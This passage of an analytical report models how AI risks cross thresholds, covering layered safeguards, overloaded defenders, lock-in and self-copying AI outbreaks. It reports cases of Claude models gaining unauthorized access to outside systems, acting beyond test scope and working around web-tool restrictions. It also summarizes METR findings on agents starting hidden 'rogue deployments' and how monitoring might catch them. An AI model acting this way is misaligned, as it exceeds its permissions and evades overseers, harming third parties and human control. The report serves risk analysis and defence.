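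Squaring the model's success rate on 24 steps predicts a success rate of about 76% on 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%. The models are small and the task is artificial, but the gap shows that multiplying success rates from short tasks can greatly overestimate reliability on longer ones. Success rates on long chains may stay low for longer than the simple formula predicts and then rise faster.

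### Jumps that come from scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then scored well above chance. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

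The mechanism is the same compounding. Take a sum with a five-digit answer, which the test marks as correct only if every digit is. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Even a one-step task can produce a jump if it has a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size,

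z = a log s + b,

where s is the size. If the test reports only whether z is above a pass mark, the result goes from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although nothing special happened to the model there.

When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with measures that gave partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves. Several later papers dispute how widely this result applies. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which performance still jumps, including modular arithmetic, and criticizes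 the test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as showing emergence.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides a counterexample by comparing models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers, even on a continuous measure. So some jumps are real, at least in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, and says that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for real jumps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the question as contested.

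Who is right matters less for real-world outcomes. A researcher can choose a score that gives partial credit, but a burglar who opens four of a safe's five locks has not opened the safe. Success is all-or-nothing when an incomplete result is worth nothing and nobody can repair it. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, but 95% of a program is worth a lot if a programmer is there to fix it. The same AI system can therefore have gradual effects as an assistant and abrupt effects when it works alone. In cybercrime, for example, a criminal may be able to sell partial access to a company's network but cannot collect a ransom for an attack that stopped halfway.

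Schaeffer's argument suggests that scoring each step of a task can give earlier warning than scoring only complete successes. If a model is 75% reliable per step, it completes a 20-step task about once in 300 attempts. A developer that tests a dangerous task of this length 100 times will therefore probably see no successes, and the same would be true at 60% or 70%. Per-step scores would show the improvement long before the first complete success. This only works if the developer knows the steps and if reliability on one step carries over to the full chain, which Zhao's experiments give some reason to doubt.

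### Safeguards in layers

Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards: training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, a monitor that watches what it does, and a barrier that keeps it off the open internet. Each stops 90% of attempts to cause harm. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts get past all three. If they share a weakness, so that whatever beats one also tends to beat the others, up to 10% do.

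Layered safeguards can lose most of their combined benefit if their weaknesses overlap even slightly. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, but 1% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three. If the safeguards are otherwise independent, about 1.1% of attacks succeed, eleven times the 0.1% the developer would expect if they were fully independent. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each still stops 90% of attacks. The developer would have to attack all three together, and would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

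Growing capability affects the two arrangements differently.

| Attempts that get past each safeguard | Past all three, independent | Past all three, fully shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 40% |

Independent safeguards are far better at every level of attacker skill, but their protection also declines faster as attackers improve. With three independent safeguards, doubling an attacker's chance of beating each one makes eight times as many attacks succeed.

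Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which safeguards shared a weakness. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. The same mistake removed the barrier to real systems and misled the models about what they were attacking, so any caution they would have shown toward real targets was less likely to help.

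### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If each attempt independently has a small probability p of getting past every safeguard, the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 63% when N equals 1/p and 95% when N equals 3/p. Three independent safeguards that each let through 10% of attempts together let through 0.1%. They will probably hold against 100 attempts, with about a 10% chance of a breach, but probably not against 1,000. If the safeguards fully share a weakness, so that any attempt that passes one passes all three, a breach is likely within ten attempts.

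Layered safeguards and repeated attempts together can produce a sharp threshold. With 1,000 attempts against three independent safeguards, the chance of at least one breach goes from 10% to 90% as the share of attempts that gets past each safeguard rises from 4.7% to 13.2%, less than a threefold increase. With a single safeguard, the share would have to rise about 22-fold for the same change. Adding independent safeguards therefore gives a developer more time before the first breach but a narrower range of capability in which to notice that one is coming.

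Repeated attempts also help attackers complete long tasks. In Ord's model, an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task 6.6 times as long as its 50% horizon. An attacker who can try 100 times will probably succeed at least once, about 19 months before the agent has a 50% chance of completing such a task in one try. Someone who gets only one try and needs 99% reliability has to wait years longer, so the same smooth progress makes the task feasible for these two users at very different times.

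All this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attacker and ending the campaign after each failed attempt, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt succeeds only about 2% of the time, even with unlimited patience. Attempts are also rarely independent, because a method that fails once may fail every time and a clever attacker learns from each failure.

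Some real incident rates are high enough that a few attempts are likely to produce at least one incident. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, five runs have about a 69% chance of producing at least one such case. At the other extreme, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four with the misconfigured tests and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident, so the count is weak evidence about the chance per opportunity, but at that volume even an event that occurs in one in 100 million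 transcripts is likely to appear.

### Evidence from real safeguards

In 2026, METR published the first systematic study of whether AI systems could escape control inside the companies that build them. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR did not think that the agents of February and March 2026 could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR's warning that rogue deployments would probably become substantially more robust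 "in the coming months".

A rogue operation is harder to sustain than to start, largely because the risk of being caught compounds with each action. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent trying to stay hidden for weeks has to complete a long series of steps without one disastrous mistake, and that current agents made obvious mistakes. Monitoring that notices only 2% of suspicious actions still has an 87% chance of noticing at least one in an operation of 100 actions. If agents became ten times as good at avoiding notice, so that monitoring noticed only 0.2% of actions, that chance would fall to 18%. The METR expert who tested Anthropic's defences estimated that a rogue model would be caught within days or at most weeks, which is reassuring only as long as agents keep making mistakes at roughly the present rate.

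METR's report describes agents at one point in time, when they could manage the early steps but not the later ones, and doesn't show a sudden failure. This is what one would expect if their abilities were growing gradually. It is also compatible with a sharp threshold ahead, because success at the whole chain could stay near zero until the weakest steps improve. Repeating the same tests on later models would help show whether there is such a threshold, and METR planned another round for later in 2026.

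The second body of evidence comes from both tests and ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

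Scattered minor breaches look more like gradual failure than sudden failure, and they fit Christiano's expectation that small problems come before large ones. The order of events fits less well, because Anthropic had reported more serious cases before these. A collection of cases also cannot establish a trend, so researchers would need to measure how often successive models take such actions under the same conditions.

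These cases also don't test stacked safeguards much, because in several of the worst ones a safeguard was missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox, a walled-off test environment, to reach outside systems it was not supposed to reach. The company did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Cutting off the internet is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but somebody has to make sure the connection is actually off, as it was supposed to be in the four incidents with the outside partner's tests.

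## Mathematical models of overloaded defenders

A safeguard that relies on human review can also fail because the reviewers have too much to check. Security teams read alerts, for example, and software maintainers read reports of flaws. More capable AI lets attackers launch more attacks and lets everyone find more flaws, so the workload can rise smoothly until it exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

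### A queue near its limit

Suppose a team can handle an average of μ reports a day, and λ arrive. In the simplest model from queueing theory, reports arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the team deals with them in order. As long as λ is below μ, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its handling is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

For a team with capacity for 100 reports a day, this gives:

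| Arrivals per day | Mean handling time | Average number of unfinished reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours (0.1 days) | 9 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |
| 101 | no limit | grows by one a day |

Reports wait even when the team has spare capacity, because they arrive in bunches and the team can't save idle hours for later. In every row but the last, the team eventually handles everything it receives, so a manager who only counts finished reports would see no problem at 99 a day.

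The size of the example is realistic. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, though some published counts are far higher. Larger teams have a sharper threshold. For a team that can handle 1,000 reports a day, the mean handling time is still only 2.4 hours when the team is 99% busy, and it reaches a day only at 999 arrivals a day.

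Delay gives even less warning when the workload is growing. If arrivals double every year, they take ten months to rise from 50 to 90 a day and less than eight weeks more to reach 100. The average delay would then still be only about half a day, because a long queue takes time to build up. Three months later it would be about nine days, and after six months about five weeks. A team that waits for long delays before it hires anyone will hire too late. Spare capacity is a better warning sign, because it shrinks steadily. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) proposes a way to estimate an organization's patching capacity from its queue of known flaws.

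Surges can overload a team that can handle its average workload. According to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), the most serious failures in security centres come from bursts of alerts, not from typical volumes. If our team can handle 100 reports a day, ten days at 150 a day would leave it 500 behind. It would then need 50 days to catch up if arrivals fell to 90 a day, and 500 days if they fell to 99.

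### False alarms, triage and extra capacity

False alarms use the same capacity as real attacks. Suppose a detector checks a million events a day, catches all ten attacks among them, and raises a false alarm on 0.008% of the rest. The team receives 90 alerts a day. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.009%, it receives 100, which is all it can handle, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Anyone who can easily trigger false alarms can therefore overload the team without attacking anything.

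AI has a similar effect on reports of software flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating a possible finding from the costs of confirming it and having maintainers review it. If AI makes only the first step cheaper, maintainers get more reports without more time to read them.

Teams can respond by adding exceptions that silence noisy alerts, but these also hide some attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that analysts add such exceptions far more often than they remove them.

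Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, helps even when reports arrive faster than the team can handle them. If 10 of 101 daily reports are serious and the team always handles those first, a serious report takes about 16 minutes on average, and only the backlog of minor ones grows. Triage can also raise capacity. Suppose a quick check takes a tenth as long as full handling and lets the team safely dismiss 60% of reports. The average report then needs half as much work, so the team can handle 200 a day, or 250 if software does the checking. These gains depend on accurate sorting, and accuracy may fall when the people doing the sorting are overloaded too.

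When arrivals are just below capacity, adding a few staff greatly shortens handling time. At 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 a day cuts the mean handling time from a day to about two hours. But if arrivals double every year, the extra 10% postpones overload by only 50 days.

### More effort on both sides

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, a system has N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

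A × (N − D) / N,

with A and D no larger than N. Take a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. When each side finds 10, attackers have about 9 that defenders have missed. When each finds 50, they have 25. But at 90 they are back to 9, and at 100 they have none.

As both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so attackers can exploit the ones defenders have missed. Later, defenders have found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army has to leave parts of a border thinly held but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

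The balance can shift quickly in the defenders' favour. If the number of flaws each side finds doubles every year, attackers take more than two years to go from 9 flaws that only they have found to 25, and then lose all 25 over the next year.

The pattern appears when four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, defenders can eventually cover every point, attackers can find gaps before then, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, 10 interceptors against 10 missiles let 2 through on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 let 200 through.

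For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that nobody introduces new flaws, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. They found that the pattern held under reasonable changes to their assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula predicts. The model has only one round, so it leaves out how long repairs take.

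*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) replies that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) objects to asking which side the balance favours. The balance can refer to how much damage attacks do, how hard they are or how often they happen, and the goal is to move it toward defence whichever side it favours.

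Whether defenders can ever cover every attack depends on whether the number of possible attacks is finite. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that repeated testing eventually covers a finite set of attacks, provided that every uncovered attack always has some minimum chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough for 99% confidence. For a million attacks, 369 rounds are enough. If the set keeps growing without limit, defenders may eventually cover each attack but always have others still uncovered. The set of attacks on AI systems may grow this way, because longer conversations and new tools create new ways to attack them.

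Limited repair capacity is a more immediate problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, but defenders must still fix it. Suppose they can fix only 30 of the 100 flaws before attackers strike. If each side finds 90, attackers have about 63 usable flaws instead of 9. Once each side can find 30, further investment in finding flaws helps only the attackers.

### The race between exploiting and patching

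Several models from 2026 address this limit. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, calculates how much AI can speed up discovery before repair falls behind. In the short run, an organization that each week can fix 100 flaws and receives 25 worth fixing can keep up with a fourfold increase but not a fivefold one.

In the long run, though, nobody can keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Suppose a company has 10,000 undiscovered flaws, creates 50 new ones a week and can fix 100 a week. If AI finds all the old flaws over 20 weeks and each new one as it appears, the backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows to 9,000. It then shrinks by 50 a week and takes about three and a half years to clear. The overload is temporary, but attackers would have plenty of time to exploit it.

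Faghani also shows that a backlog can push a spreading attack over its own threshold. Unpatched computers are easier to infect, so a longer backlog raises the attack's replication rate. Faghani used invented data to simulate a network with a few heavily connected hubs. With discovery sped up eightfold, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score down to 0.66, while weakening the connections between computers left it at 0.83. Faghani concludes that weakening connections can do more than faster repair in networks of this kind, but these figures don't support that.

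Whether a delay does harm depends on how quickly attackers work. In the simple queue with 90 arrivals a day, attackers who take one day on average to exploit a reported flaw have a 9% chance of doing so before the team fixes it. At 99 arrivals a day, the chance is 50%. If attackers take ten days on average, the chance is 1% at 90 arrivals and 9% at 99, and it reaches 50% only at 99.9. The threshold is therefore sharper when attackers are slow, since fast ones start doing damage well before the team reaches its limit.

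In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model flaws that stay open until somebody patches or exploits them. In one example, five flaws appear per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5. The paper reports 2.06 exploits per unit of time without AI, 8.24 if AI makes everything four times as fast, and 13.23 if it speeds up everything except patching. These figures are too low for a steady state, where every flaw that defenders don't patch must be exploited. The minimums would be 2.5, 10 and 17.5. The corrected figures strengthen the conclusion that AI on the attacking side alone is much worse, since exploits rise sevenfold in that case and fourfold when everything speeds up equally. With an equal speedup, each flaw is as likely to be patched as before, but four times as many flaws appear in the same period.

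*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) adds attackers who attract other attackers to the same flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity. In the paper's example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. Attacker growth rises to 0.55, above the discovery rate of 0.50, and the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still attract a finite number of exploits, but a few stay open long enough to make the average infinite.

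This result depends heavily on what AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves. If that rate doubles too, their formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, the answer is 34 again, because everything happens in half the time. The infinite average also disappears in their second model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

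### When overload feeds on itself

Exceeding the capacity of a simple queue has no dramatic effect at first. At 101 reports a day, the team in the table is only one day behind after 100 days. If arrivals then fall to 90 a day, it catches up in ten days. For overload to become a tipping point that causes runaway change, and not just growing delays, losses must reduce later defensive capacity, or attackers must reinvest their gains in further attacks.

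The feedback also has to be strong enough. Suppose a team can handle 100 incidents a day, 90 arrive from outside, and each one it misses causes r more the next day, perhaps because criminals spend the ransom on new attacks. If the team misses m incidents one day, it misses r × m − 10 the next, or none if that is negative. The arithmetic is the same if each missed incident instead takes up as much of the team's time as handling r others, for example because analysts have to rebuild damaged systems.

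When r is below one, every surge dies away. When r is 1.5, the outcome depends on the size of the surge. If the team misses 15 incidents on the first day, it misses 12.5 the next day on average and catches up within four days. If it misses 25, it misses 27.5 the next day and more than 300 ten days after the first. The tipping point is 20 missed incidents, which is the spare capacity of 10 divided by r − 1. Spare capacity therefore protects against feedback as well as against delay. Growth would eventually stop when attackers ran out of victims or people to recruit.

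Computer systems can behave the same way without an attacker. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Software resends any request that has waited four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a large enough one it spends so much time on repeated requests that the backlog keeps growing even when demand has returned to normal. Handling original requests before repeats can prevent this. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar failure in software that runs a language model. Twelve minutes after a surge, the system still hadn't recovered, even though new requests were arriving at only 60% of capacity. A security team could have the same problem if people or AI agents keep resubmitting reports that nobody has answered.

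Overload can also encourage new attackers. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) describes how, when police have a fixed capacity to punish, more crime means less risk for each criminal, which attracts still more crime. The same town can therefore settle at either a high or a low crime rate. Something similar could happen if defenders can remove only a limited number of copies of a self-copying AI system each day. Each copy would survive longer as the population grew, so the system's replication rate might be below one in a small outbreak and above one in a large one.

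How much temporary help can achieve depends on whether there is feedback. Kleiman recommends concentrating enforcement on one area until crime there falls, then moving most of it elsewhere, because the lower crime rate takes fewer police to maintain. Extra analysts could rescue an overloaded security team in the same way if feedback was causing the overload. If the team simply receives more reports than it can handle, the backlog will start growing again as soon as the extra analysts leave.

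## Models and cases of changes that are hard to reverse

A town that can settle at either a high or a low crime rate has two stable states, and which one it is in depends on its past. Such systems show *hysteresis*, which means that after a change in conditions moves the system from one state to the other, moving it back takes a larger change in the opposite direction.

Suppose an AI tool is worth 5 a month to a company if no other company uses it, and 10 if they all do, because customers and suppliers then accept its output directly. If a share x of companies uses the tool, it is worth 5 + 5x. Companies use it whenever it is worth more than it costs. Its monthly cost starts at 12, falls to 4, and then rises again.

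| Monthly cost | Share using the tool as the cost falls | Share using it as the cost rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Companies start adopting the tool when its cost falls below 5, but they abandon it only when the cost rises above 10. A cut from 5.1 to 4.9 takes the tool from no users to universal use, and raising the cost back to 5.1 does not reverse this. Between 5 and 10, both no use and universal use are stable. At a cost of 7, for example, companies give up the tool if fewer than 40% of them use it, and the rest adopt it if more than 40% do.

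### Sunk costs and uncertainty

Hysteresis can also arise when companies have no influence on one another. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms wait to invest until the price of a product is well above its long-run average cost, and then often stay in business through long periods of losses. Dixit explained this by comparing an investment to a financial option. While new information is still coming in, a firm can benefit from delaying an investment it couldn't recover, or from delaying the closure of a business that would be expensive to rebuild.

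Suppose a company can switch to AI for 100 and immediately start saving 10 a year. Next year the annual saving will either rise to 15 or fall to 5, with equal probability, and then stay there. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected savings from switching now are worth 110, for a gain of 10. If it waits a year and switches only if the saving rises, its expected gain is about 30 in today's money, so waiting is better even though switching now would be profitable. With the same odds of a 50% rise or fall, the company should switch at once only if it would initially save more than about 15.6 a year, although 9.1 would cover the cost.

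The same arithmetic applies to going back. If AI later becomes more expensive than the old way of working, and rebuilding the old procedures costs another 100, the company will put up with a loss of up to 15.6 a year, provided the loss is as uncertain as the saving was. If rebuilding costs 300, it will put up with almost 47. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* also finds that, in a broad class of models, the gap between the entry and exit points tends to widen as sunk costs rise. However, entrenched firms are more likely to leave if shocks are persistent.

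Going back probably gets harder with time, as experienced staff leave and nobody maintains the old records. A hospital that still practises working on paper could switch off a faulty AI system the same afternoon, but one that stopped practising five years ago might have to keep using a system it no longer trusts. Organisations can make going back easier by paying for staff and procedures that they rarely need, but competition gives them a reason to cut that spending.

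Sunk costs don't always make firms continue a project. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm that funds research with an unpredictable outcome. The firm is slow to start, as in Dixit's work, but it may abandon the project quickly when profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it.

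In his main model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. If this preference is worth 10 to each buyer and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, all buyers choose their favourite while neither technology leads by more than 10, and the lead drifts at random. Once the lead reaches 11, even buyers who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so its lead grows with every sale. The lead reaches 11 after 121 purchases on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

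When A's lead is 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 on B would win back the buyers who prefer B. A thousand sales later, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,001. This is why Arthur warns that small incentives can't undo lock-in. The subsidy needed would be smaller in practice, because the benefit of each further adopter eventually levels off. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that buyers' expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who think A will win have another reason to choose it.

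Economic historians have applied Arthur's framework to railways. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects to use the same one. AI agents that deal with other companies' agents could likewise become more valuable to a firm as more companies use them. A firm that went back to human staff might find that its suppliers no longer had people to take its calls, so it would be much harder for one firm to go back alone than for all of them to do so together.

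According to a critical discussion on the legal website FindLaw, "lock-in" in this literature refers only to being stuck with something inferior when people know of a better alternative and could switch to it cheaply. An organisation that keeps using AI because AI does the job better is not locked in by that definition. The safety question is whether people could stop using an AI system if they learned that it was dangerous, regardless of why they adopted it.

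### Outbreaks that survive when R falls below one

In the basic model of self-copying AI, an outbreak slows as it uses up vulnerable machines, so pushing R below one always ends it. Epidemiologists have found models in which an established disease persists even with R below one. They call this a *backward bifurcation*. Dushoff, Huang and Castillo-Chavez explain in *Backwards bifurcations and catastrophe in simple models of fatal diseases* that it happens when a spreading disease raises its own reproductive rate by more than the loss of susceptible people lowers it. In their model, deaths in one group shift contacts to other groups, where the disease may spread more easily.

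Limited medical care can have the same effect. According to *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021), a backward bifurcation can occur when treatment capacity is too low, but not when it is sufficient.

A simple model shows how overloaded defenders could do the same for self-copying AI. The AI system can run on 12,000 machines, and a machine becomes vulnerable again after defenders clean it. R₀ is the replication rate when there are very few copies. As the number of copies N grows, defenders take longer to reach each one, so that a copy lasts twice as long when there are 4,000. The replication rate at any moment is then

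R = R₀ × (1 − N/12,000) × (1 + N/4,000).

The first bracket is the share of machines still free, and the second is the gain in survival. While N is small, the gain in survival grows faster than the share of free machines shrinks, so R rises as the outbreak spreads.

| R₀ | Starting from a few copies | Starting from 8,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | dies out | dies out |
| 0.8 | dies out | settles at 6,000 |
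| 0.9 | dies out | settles at about 7,300 |
| 1.01 | may die out by chance, otherwise grows to about 8,100 | settles at about 8,100 |

If defenders never fell behind, an outbreak at R₀ = 1.01 would level off at about 120 copies. In this model they can fall behind, and the outbreak reaches about 8,100 copies. To eliminate it by lowering R₀ alone, defenders then have to push R₀ below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the outcome depends on how many copies already exist. At R₀ = 0.8, the threshold is 2,000 copies, so a single clean-up that leaves fewer than that would end the outbreak.

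Hadeler and Van den Driessche (1997), in *Backward bifurcation in epidemic control*, concluded that in such cases the turning point, rather than the reproduction number, measures the effort that elimination requires. The turning point is 0.75 in this example. *Backward bifurcation and hysteresis in models of recurrent tuberculosis* gives an example with a turning point of 0.53.

Backward bifurcations may be rare in practice. *Dose-limited interventions in an epidemiological model* (2026) tested many combinations of parameters in a vaccination model, and only 0.15% met the condition for a backward bifurcation. In all of these, immunity from infection faded at least 5.7 times as fast as immunity from the vaccine. The model above has a different mechanism, overloaded defenders, so the percentage doesn't carry over to AI. A backward bifurcation in that model requires defenders to begin falling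 behind well before the outbreak runs out of machines to infect. Nobody has measured whether this would happen in a real AI outbreak.

Copies are also harder to remove when they have no central host. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user at once. If 1,000 copies are running on other people's machines and defenders remove 99% of them, about ten remain, which at R = 1.1 would probably be enough to restart lasting growth. To have a 90% chance of removing all 1,000 in one sweep, defenders would need about a 99.99% chance of catching each copy.

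### Downloaded weights and how soon they arrive

Even if defenders removed every running copy of a model, anyone who had saved its weights could start it again. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete only its own copy. Laboratory experiments on replication already use open-weight models.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Some models have few guardrails to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

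How long a new ability takes to reach this point depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on a broad index of capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier open-weight flagships were roughly two to six months behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

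Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at about four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap would close if both rates continued.

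For hacking, the estimates are a little higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, instead found a smaller gap in hacking than in overall ability for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from February, but its overall ability similar to that of one from the previous December.

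The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. An average can also hide a weakness in the skill that matters most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 did better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test. A reasonable estimate of the gap is three to seven months, and longer for abilities that public benchmarks measure badly. Raschka notes that developers may also have had equally capable private models for some time before the measured gap begins.

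Governments can still influence future releases. In October 2026, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The prohibited list includes core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Without this exemption, the rule would be close to unenforceable for weights that people abroad have already downloaded. The draft also does not cover access through programming interfaces, which a supplier can cut off later.

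### What people have managed to reverse

A change is strictly irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, however much money or effort they spend. Publishing a model's weights comes very close, because nobody can check that every copy is gone. Most of the other changes in this section can be reversed with money or effort, and people have sometimes done so.

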